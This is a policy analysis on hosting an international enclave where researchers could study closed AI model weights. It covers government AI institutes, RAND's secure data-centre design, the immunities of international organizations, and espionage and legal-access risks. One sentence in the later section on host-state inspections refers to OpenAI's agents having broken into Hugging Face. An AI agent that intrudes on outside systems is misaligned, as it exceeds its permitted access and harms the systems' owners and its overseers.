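The US centre also works by agreement. It signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated the terms to suit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI* reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It can't compel companies either, but the United States is their home state and can influence them in many other ways, including by buying their products. An American government site would probably be the easiest for a developer to accept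 and the hardest for foreign researchers.

### Whether a government has held the weights

There appears to be no public account of either institute holding a closed model's weights, or of the terms on which a developer would deliver them. The nearest evidence is NIST's notice of the American centre's May agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the centre, wrote that developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments.

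Testing a model with its safeguards off is little evidence that the centre holds the weights, because a company can switch off safeguards and still give testers only remote access. Testing on classified networks is stronger evidence. These networks normally have no link to the public internet, so a model tested on one has to run on machines inside it. But those machines could belong to a cloud company with its own classified data centres, in which case the weights would have left the developer without the centre ever holding them.

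President Trump set out some terms for such access in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The framework has to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, leaks by insiders, and intellectual property. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. It also gives no one a right to enforce it against the government, so a developer whose weights leaked from a federal laboratory could not sue under the order alone.

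Thirty days may be enough to test whether a model can hack into a bank, but it is too short for most research on a model's internals, which often begins with weeks of building tools to read them. An enclave would therefore need a separate agreement with a much longer term.

### What a purpose-built site needs

An existing laboratory might not be secure enough to persuade a developer. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, describes a building meant to protect a trained model from the most capable state attackers, a standard RAND calls Security Level 5. Inference means running a trained model to answer users' requests.

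RAND's design divides the system into partitions, so that an intruder who breaks into one cannot easily reach the others. Data diodes between the partitions carry information in one direction only. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back, whatever the software does. Messages between partitions follow mathematically verified protocols. The builders also leave out every unnecessary feature, since each one gives an attacker something more to try.

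This security makes the building awkward to use because its connections are limited, its software stays fixed, and few people can get in. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not general use. RAND says builders could start with proven technologies and urges them to begin detailed design and prototypes. The engineering argument may be sound, but the design still needs to be tested in a working building.

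The requirement that software stay fixed would be the biggest obstacle for an enclave. A scientist who studies a model's internals writes new programs, often several in a day, and each needs to read the weights. The facility would have to review every program or isolate it in a partition as if it were hostile. RAND's restrictions on physical access would be easier to accommodate, because researchers could work at terminals elsewhere in the building and never enter the machine room.

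The design's one-way links suggest a way to release results under a daily limit. If the weights fill one terabyte and the enclave releases at most 100 megabytes of reviewed results a day, a thief who hid pieces of the weights in those results would need more than 27 years to get them all out, but the limit would not protect the developer's know-how.

### Who can work in a secure room

The rules that make a SCIF attractive to a developer could keep out most of the research body's staff. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, though agencies can grant a foreigner limited access when they need rare expertise. Britain is somewhat more flexible about nationality, but it usually expects about ten years' residence for its highest clearance, partly because time spent abroad is hard to check. Governments share secrets with their allies under security agreements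 and mark documents with the countries that may see them. A Canadian might therefore get into an American room fairly easily, an Indian scientist with great difficulty, and a Chinese one almost certainly not at all. Staff can escort visitors without clearance once the secret material has been put away, but that isn't practical for six months of research.

The host state could avoid much of this by leaving the enclave unclassified. American nuclear weapons laboratories have unclassified areas where foreign scientists run experiments after security checks, and the World Health Organization's BioHub keeps virus samples in a Swiss government laboratory. The enclave would still have the state's guards and counter-intelligence.

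But the state would still have a say over which individuals could take part. It issues the visas and can turn someone away based on intelligence it will not share with the research body. It can also restrict who may use the models. Earlier in 2026, according to Business Standard, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A rule like that would shut out a Korean scientist who had lived in California for years, whether or not the room was classified.

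### What the state can withhold

An unclassified project can become classified. The American classification order of 2009 covers information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Officials could therefore classify a researcher's notes much more easily if she wrote them on federal machines in a federal laboratory than in a company's office. If she found a way to make a model attack power stations, officials would have a good reason to keep the method secret, at least until the company had fixed the weakness, and she could lose access to her own work. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to redact findings only for a limited time, but a state is unlikely to promise in advance when it will lift a classification.

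Executive Order 14409 has the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decide, after consulting other officials, which models have hacking abilities dangerous enough to need early government review. The benchmarks for that decision are classified. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objected that the same director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposed using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors, since they have secure buildings and technical staff and do not depend on AI companies for money. Such a centre might also host an enclave better than a ministry would, but foreign researchers could still spend a year there studying a model without learning the government's threshold for early review.

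The government has also kept the review framework confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies must publish results or disclose who took part.

A host state can withhold information without classifying it. In January 2026, Narayan was asked whether the UK institute had received particular companies' models before release, and replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Rost adds that nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses access. In a letter of 7 September, the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm its request for a meeting. A foreign science ministry with researchers at the institute would have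 even fewer ways to get answers than British MPs do.

### How a government can change its mind

Both institutes changed names and priorities in 2025. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its remit moved towards national security. Rost notes that bias, discrimination and wider social harms fell outside its scope. The change mattered less for an enclave's main subject. Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament in a letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so research on whether a model secretly pursues its own goals would still fit.

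The American change would have affected an international enclave much more. The government renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus towards national security. Hurel and colleagues report that its tasks came to include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, which would make it ill-suited to host a research body with Chinese members.

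In 2026 President Trump told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre took a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, leaving the centre without a permanent director. In November the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) cited two former officials who said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had stopped publishing its research, though it helped write federal guidance on AI incidents, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* described in October. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

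A research body that had moved into the American institute in late 2024 would have had to renegotiate almost every time the institute's leadership changed. Companies worried about this instability too, and in October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that urged Congress to establish the institute in law, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Legislation would make it harder for a new minister to change a host's direction, though a later legislature could still do so. A long lease would also help, because the research body could at least claim compensation if the government broke it.

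### A state's office in another country

A government could also run an enclave abroad, close to the developers. In May 2024 the UK institute announced that it would open its first overseas office in San Francisco that summer. BusinessCloud reported that the aim was to recruit from Silicon Valley. If the office had an enclave, British officials could choose the researchers and keep the logs, and the developer's engineers would be a short drive away.

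But it would still be an office in California, and American police with a warrant could normally enter it even if a foreign government ran it. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 makes embassy premises inviolable, but a state needs the host's express consent to open embassy offices outside the city where the embassy is. A companion treaty of 1963 protects consulates, though only the parts used exclusively for consular work. Britain has a consulate in San Francisco, but testing AI models is not obviously consular work, so moving the terminals there might not help.

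Britain would also have state immunity, which protects a foreign government from many lawsuits and shields much of its property from creditors. That could matter in a dispute with a contractor or a former employee, but it wouldn't by itself keep the police out.

Britain could ask the United States to grant the office a protected status, but it would be asking the same government that had told American companies to withhold their models from the institute. The status would also last only as long as the United States allowed. In 2017, for example, the United States ordered Russia to close its consulate in San Francisco, and American officials inspected the building afterwards over Russian protests.

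## What do an international organization's privileges and immunities give an enclave?

The United States did not need Russia's consent to close the Russian consulate in San Francisco, but a state that hosts an international organization has often given up that freedom by treaty. In September 2017 the Netherlands signed a host-state agreement with the United Nations for a centre on artificial intelligence and robotics in The Hague, which belongs to the UN's crime and justice research institute, UNICRI. *Gastlandverdrag tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Naties* (2017), published in the Dutch government's treaty series, Tractatenblad, ends if both sides consent, the centre leaves the country or the centre completes its mandate, and no clause lets the Dutch government cancel it alone.

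The centre's agreement is the closest thing to a first draft for an enclave, because it covers a small research office and its drafters had electronic records in mind. There is no public sign, though, that the centre holds any company's closed model.

### Where the protection comes from

In practice, states grant these protections in writing, through a founding treaty, a general convention, a host-state agreement or a designation under national law. Many organizations rely on several of these at once. A body does not acquire the protections just by having members from many countries or doing useful work. Some lawyers argue that customary international law gives every treaty organization a basic immunity, but a developer would be unlikely to hand over its model weights on that basis.

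ITER, the fusion reactor project in southern France, uses most of them. Its members are China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The founding agreement, accompanied by the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), entitles ITER to the privileges and immunities it needs for its functions in each member's territory. Because that wording leaves room for argument about what ITER needs, most members added a separate agreement on immunities. The United States is not among the parties listed in Pintat's report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* (2008). President Bush instead designated ITER under an American statute in November 2007. The ITER Organization explains that France needed its own agreement because Euratom,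 not France, had joined the founding treaty.

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) binds each member state that joins it. The Netherlands joined in 1948 and the United States only in 1970. Because UNICRI is part of the UN, the Convention protected its Hague centre from the start, and the Dutch agreement added detail. A similar convention of 1947 protects the UN's specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization. According to UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988), governments have often used the two conventions as models when a new intergovernmental organization sets up its headquarters. The drafters of an enclave treaty would probably do the same, and so start with clauses written for paper files and diplomatic bags.

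The American statute, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, lets the president designate, by executive order, a public international organization in which the United States takes part under a treaty or an Act of Congress. The organization's archives become inviolable, and officials may not search its property. But the president can also limit or revoke a designation, so an enclave in the United States with no other protection would depend on the president's goodwill. When President Reagan designated Interpol, the police cooperation body, in 1983, he left out the protection against searches, and Interpol did not get it until President Obama granted it in 2009.

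A company, a charity such as METR, or a loose group such as the network of national AI institutes has no right to these privileges and immunities, whatever its contracts say, but a willing state can make an exception. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is legally a Swiss foundation, yet Switzerland gave it a headquarters agreement in 2004 and the United States designated it in 2006. A research body founded by companies and universities could ask for the same treatment, but it would have to ask each state separately because it would have no treaty binding them all.

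The quickest way to get strong protection is therefore to put the enclave inside the UN. But the UN would then run it. The Secretary-General would appoint its head and decide when to lift anyone's immunity, so a developer's home state might prefer a smaller body whose members it had helped to choose.

### The building

Under the Dutch agreement, officials may not enter the UNICRI centre on duty without the consent of its head or someone the head has designated. Nobody may carry out a court order inside without that consent either, and this expressly includes seizing private property. This would protect a developer that kept ownership of the machines, because a creditor who won a judgment against it in a Dutch court could not have bailiffs seize the servers without consent.

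The same rule could work against the developer. If the developer had a dispute with the research body and wanted its weights back, it could sue only if the research body agreed to be sued. Even if it won, it might still be unable to send anyone to collect them. A developer would want the contract to specify how it gets the model back, and would probably want to hold an encryption key without which the copy is useless.

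Fire is the usual exception to the need for consent. In The Hague the authorities may presume consent in a fire or "other emergency requiring prompt protective action", but only if they cannot reach the head or a deputy in time. The Assembly of States Parties' *Basic principles governing a headquarters agreement*, which the member states of the International Criminal Court approved for its headquarters, presume consent in any such emergency, without that condition. The UK government's *UK European Forest Institute Host Country Agreement* (2024) adds that anyone who entered this way must leave at once if the head of the office asks.

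An enclave could have emergencies that these drafters had no reason to consider. If a model under study got onto an outside network and began attacking a hospital, the police might want to cut the power to the machine room. Under the Dutch wording, they could make a good case that this was an emergency, but if the organization's head answered the phone and refused, they would have no right to enter. An enclave agreement should name this situation and give someone the authority to act, perhaps by placing a power switch outside the inviolable area.

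### The files

The United Nations Convention has a separate rule for archives, which reaches further than the rule for premises. The UN's archives, and all documents "belonging to it or held by it", are inviolable wherever they are. A notebook stays protected when its author takes it to a hotel, and so does a log file on a rented server. This protection would solve the problem of the Capital One report, at least in the courts of states bound by the Convention. A judge could not compel the research body to produce its notes about a model, but could still order the developer to produce its own.

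The UN would hold the developer's weights without owning them. Under the 1946 text, that is enough to make them part of its archives if a court accepts that a file of numbers is a document. The Dutch agreement removes most of the doubt by covering papers and documents in whatever form, as well as materials, that the centre holds or owns or that are on their way to or from it. Its separate property clause also covers intellectual property that the centre holds without owning, and forbids search, seizure, confiscation and expropriation.

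The principles for the criminal court are narrower. They protect documents and other materials "belonging to the Court". If an enclave agreement copied that phrase, it would protect the researchers' notes but might not protect the company's weights, which would still belong to the company. A developer's lawyers should look for this difference, which a science ministry could overlook.

These clauses restrain the host state and the other states that accept them, but they do not stop the organization from reading everything in the building. Inviolability does not protect a developer from the research body's staff, so a developer worried about them has to rely on locks, logs and the contract.

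### Messages in and out

UN bodies may use codes and may send and receive sealed bags that customs officers treat like diplomatic bags. Governments may not censor their official communications. The Dutch agreement extends this protection to electronic data and lets the centre run its own satellite and radio equipment. These rights exist because a host state could influence an organization's actions if it could read the organization's letters to its members.

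The law gives the research body the right to send encrypted messages and sealed packages that no outside officer may open, which would be awkward in an enclave meant to let very little out. A hard drive in a diplomatic bag would pass through Schiphol airport as easily as meeting minutes. The developer could not change that rule, but it could ask the research body to promise, while keeping its legal right, that nothing leaves the secure rooms without joint review and that its protected channel runs only from the offices upstairs.

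Both the Convention and the Dutch agreement free the UN from import and export restrictions on articles for its official use. That exemption would help a research body bring in restricted chips as far as Dutch law is concerned, but a developer in California would still need the US government's permission to send them. ITER's founding agreement is more explicit about this limit, since it requires no member to transfer technology contrary to its export laws.

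### The people

UN staff have functional immunity, so nobody can take them to court for what they say, write or do in their official role, even after they leave the job. If a researcher wrote a damaging report on a model as part of her work, the developer could not sue her for it in a Dutch court, even if it believed she had revealed a trade secret. This immunity helps protect the research body from companies that want to suppress its findings.

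A researcher who sold the weights to a rival company would not be acting in an official role, so functional immunity would not cover her. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a scientist who shows restricted charts to a colleague at a conference and calls it consultation. In 1999, the International Court of Justice considered who decides whether an act was official, in a dispute about Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian jurist who worked as an independent UN investigator. Companies had sued him in Malaysia over a magazine interview. The court advised that when the Secretary-General finds that someone spoke in an official role, national judges must presume that the finding is correct and may set it aside only for the most compelling reasons. A developer that sued a researcher would therefore start at a serious disadvantage.

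Some staff have more than functional immunity. In The Hague, the head of the centre has the status of an ambassador, and foreign officials at the UN's senior professional grade, P-5, or above have the status of diplomats of similar rank. Diplomatic immunity from criminal prosecution extends to private acts. If a P-5 scientist from abroad stole a model, Dutch prosecutors could not charge her unless the UN lifted her immunity, but they could charge a P-4 colleague for the same theft. Dutch nationals and permanent residents have only functional immunity at any grade, and interns have none. These rules matter little in a small policy office, but senior people in an enclave might have the widest access to the weights, so a developer should ask the host and the organization to drop diplomatic status for anyone who can access the model.

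Most researchers in an enclave would be visitors rather than staff. The United Nations Convention calls outsiders on temporary assignments experts on mission. They have functional immunity and inviolable papers, and they are immune from arrest and detention during the mission, including their journeys. The Convention alone does not give ordinary staff immunity from arrest and detention, so a visiting scientist could be harder to arrest than a permanent employee. To claim this status in the Netherlands, a visitor would need to be working for the centre and have a certificate from its head giving the dates of the mission. A professor who came to pursue her own project would probably not qualify.

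ITER's arrangement is different. Its agreement with France, published in *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008), gives experts functional immunity but no protection from arrest. Researchers whom member states send as visitors don't need French work or residence permits while they work for ITER, but the agreement gives them no immunity from the courts. An American or Chinese physicist can therefore work inside inviolable buildings and still be taken to a French court for what she does there. This looks like the better model for an enclave, because the research body would keep control of its rooms and records, and the developer would know that a visitor who stole from it could be prosecuted.

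### Lifting immunity

Immunity belongs to the organization, which can waive it. Under the 1946 Convention, the Secretary-General has the right and the duty to waive the immunity of a staff member or an expert on mission when, in his opinion, it would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. That duty depends on his own opinion, which neither a prosecutor nor a developer can force him to change.

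Immunity is much harder to waive at ITER. Its Council, on which all seven members sit, must agree unanimously to waive the immunity of the organization, its director-general or its staff. If a Russian employee of ITER faced a French charge related to his official work, Russia could prevent the waiver by withholding its vote.

If an enclave had rival governments on its council, a member government that had recruited the thief would have a vote on whether she could stand trial. The simplest remedy is to write into the treaty that no immunity applies to taking, copying or disclosing a developer's files without permission. ITER's agreement with France offers a minor precedent for such an exception, since it excludes traffic offences from staff immunity.

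### What the host owes, and what it gets back

The Netherlands must use due diligence to keep intruders out of the UNICRI centre and must provide police protection around it. It must also police the interior if the centre's head asks and the authorities consider it necessary. The principles for the criminal court contain a broader duty to take effective and adequate measures for the court's security. This protection is roughly what any embassy gets. A government site offers more, because police at the gate do not vet visitors and can do little against hackers, who have broken into international organizations' networks before.

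The host must also let people in. The Dutch government has agreed to facilitate the entry of the centre's officials, experts and interns, and to issue their visas free of charge and as promptly as possible. The UN's dealings with the United States show that a host has more room to refuse than this wording suggests. When Congress approved the headquarters agreement in 1947, it stressed the right of the United States to control the entry of foreigners, as the United Nations noted at the time. The United Nations (1953) was willing to arrange controls on people whose visas confined them to the headquarters area, but it would not recognize an American right to keep people out of headquarters on security grounds. The disagreement has persisted. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. A research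 body cannot temporarily move its machines to another country, so before it chooses a site it should settle whether the host will admit scientists from every member.

In return, the organization may not shelter people from the law. The Hague centre must prevent its premises from becoming a refuge for anyone avoiding arrest or justice under Dutch law, and the criminal court's principles contain a similar rule. The treaty governing embassies contains no such explicit duty, which is partly why Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, could live in Ecuador's London embassy for almost seven years. The British forestry agreement expressly includes people under an extradition or deportation order in its ban on refuge. An enclave would need the same provision, because the developer's home state is the most likely to bring charges over a stolen model.

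### The law inside

Embassies and the UN headquarters are part of the host country's territory, though people often think of them as foreign soil. The UN's agreement with the United States places the headquarters district "under the control and authority of the United Nations", but it also applies federal, state and local law there and gives American courts jurisdiction over what happens inside, unless the agreement or the Convention provides otherwise. The Dutch agreement and the principles for the criminal court follow the same pattern. A researcher who punched a guard in an enclave in The Hague would be breaking Dutch law. The police would need permission to enter and arrest her, or they could wait until she left.

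The organization can displace some of that law with its own rules. The Hague centre applies whatever UN rules it needs for its functions, and a Dutch law that conflicts with one of them does not apply on the premises. If the two sides disagree about whether a conflict exists, either can take the matter to three arbitrators after three months. Until the arbitrators decide, the UN rule prevails. For example, if a Dutch regulation required laboratories to give inspectors their access logs and a UN rule kept the logs confidential, the centre could refuse to produce them while the arbitration lasted.

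The organization's main day-to-day sanction is to remove people, by dismissing an employee or sending a visitor away. The criminal court's principles mention the power to expel or exclude people who break its rules. For a serious theft, the organization still has to turn to a state.

A host state can keep applying much of its own law to an international organization, as France does with ITER. Article 14 of ITER's founding agreement requires it to observe French law on health and safety, nuclear materials, radiation, licensing, the environment and security against malicious acts such as sabotage and theft. Under another article, ITER's immunity doesn't lessen this duty. The site is inviolable, but ITER is also a nuclear operator under French law and needs French permits.

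France enforces these laws largely by inspection. Its agreement with ITER provides for five to ten nuclear-safety inspections a year, some unannounced, and treats the director-general as having consented to them in advance. Inspectors can make further visits when they find something wrong, and they send their findings to the director-general in writing. Separate protocols cover labour inspections and French classified information that ITER receives. The regulator can also hold up the work, as it did in January 2022 when it declined to let ITER begin welding the reactor vessel together until the project had answered its questions about radiation shielding and the weight that the building could bear.

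After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a host state could reasonably insist on similar inspections of an enclave, to check that the machines had no outside connection. The agreement could set the number and purpose of visits, as ITER's does. But French inspectors at ITER check concrete and radiation, and they aren't suspected of wanting to copy the reactor. An inspector in an enclave's machine room would work for a government that might want the model weights stored there. The agreement would therefore have to limit inspectors to cables, power and network equipment, and require someone from the research body to accompany them.

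CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also spans a border. Switzerland signed an agreement on its status in 1955, and in 1965 the site expanded into France under further agreements. Swiss law applies on the Swiss side and French law on the French side, except where CERN's immunities or its own rules displace them. This works for most purposes because CERN's internal rules apply across the whole site. Where the two national systems still conflicted, the states had to negotiate. In 2010 France and Switzerland agreed how to choose between their laws for contractors whose services span the border, and the two states and CERN signed a joint agreement on radiation safety. A border site for an enclave might appeal to some people because no single host would control all of it, but it would also bring two police forces, two criminal codes and many extra negotiations.

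CERN and ITER are poor models for secrecy. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, and ITER must make its scientific results widely available after a reasonable time for legal protection. Their members built the machines together and wanted to share what they learned. An enclave studies property that belongs to someone else, so its treaty would need a narrower duty to publish and would need to state clearly what the developer may withhold and for how long.

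### How long it takes

| Agreement | Main dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| UN headquarters, New York | Site chosen December 1946, signed June 1947, in force November 1947 | 11 months |
| International Criminal Court, The Hague | Principles approved September 2002, signed June 2007, in force March 2008 | Five and a half years |
| ITER, France | Site chosen June 2005, signed November 2007, in force April 2008 | Two years and nine months |
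| UN centre on AI, The Hague | Signed and in force 7 September 2017 | In force the same day |
| UN Development Programme office, The Hague | Signed and in force 5 February 2025 | In force the same day |
| European Space Agency sites, France | Signed March 2023, approval bill dated December 2025 | More than two years and eight months |

The length of the negotiations before the two agreements that took effect on signature is not public. UNICRI had run a programme on AI and robotics since 2014, according to IISD, a policy research institute, but that does not show when its talks with the Dutch began. Parliament, however, need not delay a UN body. The Dutch parliament approved the UN's immunities by law in 1947, so the government could bring the 2017 agreement into force without a new vote. The 2025 agreement for the UN Development Programme also took effect on signature, according to the Dutch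 treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Host State Agreement*, 2025). Hungary moved quickly too. United Nations University's *New UNU Institute in Hungary Will Advance Research* (2025) announced a signed host agreement in November 2025, the same year as the study that had assessed the idea.

A new organization has to wait for its founding treaty as well. The Soviet Union proposed the project that became ITER in 1985, and the members signed the treaty in 2006. A European Commission paper shows that, once the members had chosen the site, they saved time by drafting the main provisions of the headquarters agreement alongside the treaty. ITER and France signed their agreement 13 days after the treaty came into force, and the French parliament approved it about three months later. Approval can take longer. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation de l’accord* (2025) is a bill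 to approve an agreement with the European Space Agency that the government had signed in March 2023.

States can grant an organization privileges and immunities before its founding agreement takes effect. In November 2006, almost a year before the ITER treaty took effect, the European Commission gave ITER provisional legal capacity, privileges and immunities throughout the European Community. The same decision required ITER to obey French safety and security law. The criminal court's principles also called for its headquarters agreement to apply provisionally. An enclave could use such a period to recruit staff and test its security on an older model. A developer would be wise to keep its newest weights out of the enclave until the host's parliament had voted on the agreement.

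## What can inviolability not protect against?

A host-state agreement restrains only the officials it binds, even after the host's parliament has approved it. A foreign hacker who attacks the UNICRI centre's network in The Hague is already breaking Dutch law, and the agreement adds no further deterrent. It also does little to stop a researcher from smuggling files out, or a judge in San Francisco from ordering the developer to hand over whatever it controls.

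### A rented car in The Hague

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence officers caught four men from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in a hotel car park in The Hague. The hotel is next door to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body that checks compliance with the ban on those weapons. In the boot of the men's rented car was an antenna connected to equipment for capturing the passwords of people who used the OPCW's Wi-Fi. The OPCW was then working on the nerve agent that had poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and on a reported chemical attack in Douma, Syria. Russia, as a member of the OPCW, was spying on an organization it helped to govern.

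American prosecutors charged the four that October, along with three other GRU officers. They said the GRU sent teams to its targets in person when remote hacking failed. An enclave with no outside connection would also push spies to come in person. Its secure rooms could do without Wi-Fi, but the offices upstairs, where researchers draft their findings, probably could not.

The Dutch put the men on a plane the same day. Nobody arrested them, partly because all four carried diplomatic passports. That is the usual explanation, but a passport alone does not give its holder immunity. A diplomat is normally immune in the country that has accepted him, and these men were visitors, not members of the embassy's staff. The Dutch intelligence services that caught them also had no power of arrest, and a trial would have meant explaining in open court how the services had found the team. Expulsion stopped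 the attack within hours and left the equipment in Dutch hands, but the men went home. A developer whose model attracted such a team could expect much the same outcome.

The International Criminal Court, also in The Hague, detected an intrusion in September 2023 and said a month later that the evidence pointed to espionage. In June 2025 it announced another "sophisticated and targeted" attack, which it said it had quickly contained. It named no culprit either time. The Court's archives are inviolable under its agreements, which would help if a prosecutor wanted to use the stolen files against it, but no one can enforce that protection against an unidentified intruder.

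The host can also break its own promise in secret. In August 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had cracked the encryption of the UN's video conferences the year before. The number of calls the agency could decrypt rose from 12 to 458 in about three weeks. The UN sought assurances, and in October its spokesman said the United States had promised not to monitor UN communications. He would not say whether it had done so in the past. A research body that caught its host listening could probably obtain no more than this.

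### People with a badge

In April 2022 a man with a Brazilian passport in the name of Viktor Muller Ferreira landed in the Netherlands to start an internship at the International Criminal Court. He had a master's degree from Johns Hopkins University. According to the Dutch intelligence service, he was Sergey Cherkasov, a GRU officer who had spent years building a false identity. The Court had begun investigating the war in Ukraine the month before. Immigration officers refused him entry and sent him back to Brazil, where a court imprisoned him for using false documents.

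The Court's premises were inviolable throughout, but its protection came from a host with a good intelligence service and the power to turn a traveller away at the airport. A research body will want to limit the host's power to refuse entry, since a host could use it to keep out a member state's scientists for political reasons. But if the body limits that power too tightly, it may lose its best defence against someone posing as a researcher, because an international organization normally has no intelligence service and relies on what its members choose to share.

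Vetting does less to catch someone who changes after joining. Rainer Rupp, a West German economist, worked at NATO headquarters from 1977 to 1989 and passed secret documents to East Germany for most of that time. NATO had guards, clearances and classified registries, but investigators identified him only after the East German state had collapsed. A German court convicted him in 1994. An enclave would probably have stricter limits on copying than NATO had, but it would be trying to detect the same kind of person.

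An insider may also leak out of conviction. In 2019 an internal engineering assessment from the OPCW's Douma inquiry appeared online. Its author disagreed with the organization's published conclusion about how gas cylinders got to the site. The next year, investigators concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. In an enclave, the equivalent would be a researcher who believed that a model was dangerous and that the developer had used its redaction rights to suppress her evidence. She would not be stealing weights, and many people would sympathize with her. The simplest precaution against such a leak is a credible way to appeal redactions, which OpenAI's 2026 agreements with its assessors only partly provide.

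### Builders and suppliers

China paid for the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, and a Chinese state company built it. It opened in 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night between midnight and two o'clock for five years, until the Union's technicians noticed the traffic in 2017. The newspaper also described microphones hidden in desks and walls. China's ambassador to the Union called the report absurd, and the head of the Union's Commission also denied it. Le Monde relied on unnamed sources, and no one has published the technical evidence.

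In December 2020 Reuters described an internal Union memo about suspected Chinese hackers who had copied footage from the building's security cameras. Japanese experts had tipped off the Union. China denied this allegation too. The Reuters report makes the earlier story somewhat easier to believe, but the two describe different methods, so the second would not confirm the first even if it were entirely accurate.

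Better-documented cases concern governments. In the 1980s the United States found that Soviet builders had filled the structure of its new Moscow embassy with listening devices. It stopped the work and eventually had American workers rebuild the top floors with American materials. UN bodies have the right to use codes, but this too protects their messages only if the equipment's manufacturer is trustworthy. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss firm Crypto AG in 1970 and for decades read the messages of many governments that used its cipher machines.

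Host states often supply the building for an international organization, as the Netherlands did for the criminal court. An enclave would need a say in who constructs the building, installs the cameras and services the air conditioning, and members would argue about contractors from each other's countries. One practical answer is to let several members inspect the building while the walls are still open, and to keep the machine room small enough to take apart.

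### When a supplier obeys its own government

A supplier can also harm an organization by obeying the laws of the supplier's home country. In February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions against people who worked on the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and of allies such as Israel, and his administration first sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss service. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the Court as a whole, though it acknowledged that it had been in contact with the Court about what it called the disconnection of the sanctioned official. The exact sequence of events remains disputed.

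By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that he had trouble using bank cards in Europe. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the Court would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. No American official had to enter the Court or serve a document on it. Washington gave orders to companies it could penalize, and they stopped supplying people in The Hague.

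A research body could not replace its developer the way the Court could replace its email provider, because the developer owns what the research body is there to study. If the United States sanctioned the research body's director, an American developer would have to stop dealing with him or seek a licence. The enclave would also depend on chips, repair parts and software updates that come largely from American companies. Stocking spare parts and keeping working copies of the software would let it keep running for a while, perhaps long enough to finish an experiment.

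### Files that the developer controls

A home state's investigators may also want the enclave's records. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that a US warrant did not reach Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress settled the question in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, while the case was before the Supreme Court. Communications and cloud providers must now produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it.

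Investigators still need a warrant or another suitable order. The company can ask a judge to cancel or narrow it if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance would break the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the Netherlands and Switzerland, the likeliest homes for a new international organization, had none as of the last reports. Courts can weigh conflicts with other countries' laws under older principles, but the results are less certain. In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Microsoft's legal director in France, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

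Under this rule, control of an enclave's data matters more than where the data is stored. If the developer's engineers can open the session logs in Geneva from their desks in San Francisco, an American court can order them to do so. Ordinary American subpoena rules allow this, as does the CLOUD Act, though the Act applies only to providers of certain services. If the research body keeps its logs on its own machines and holds the only key, the developer has nothing to hand over. A cloud provider that stored the logs without the key could deliver only encrypted data, since the Act doesn't require companies to be able to decrypt what they store.

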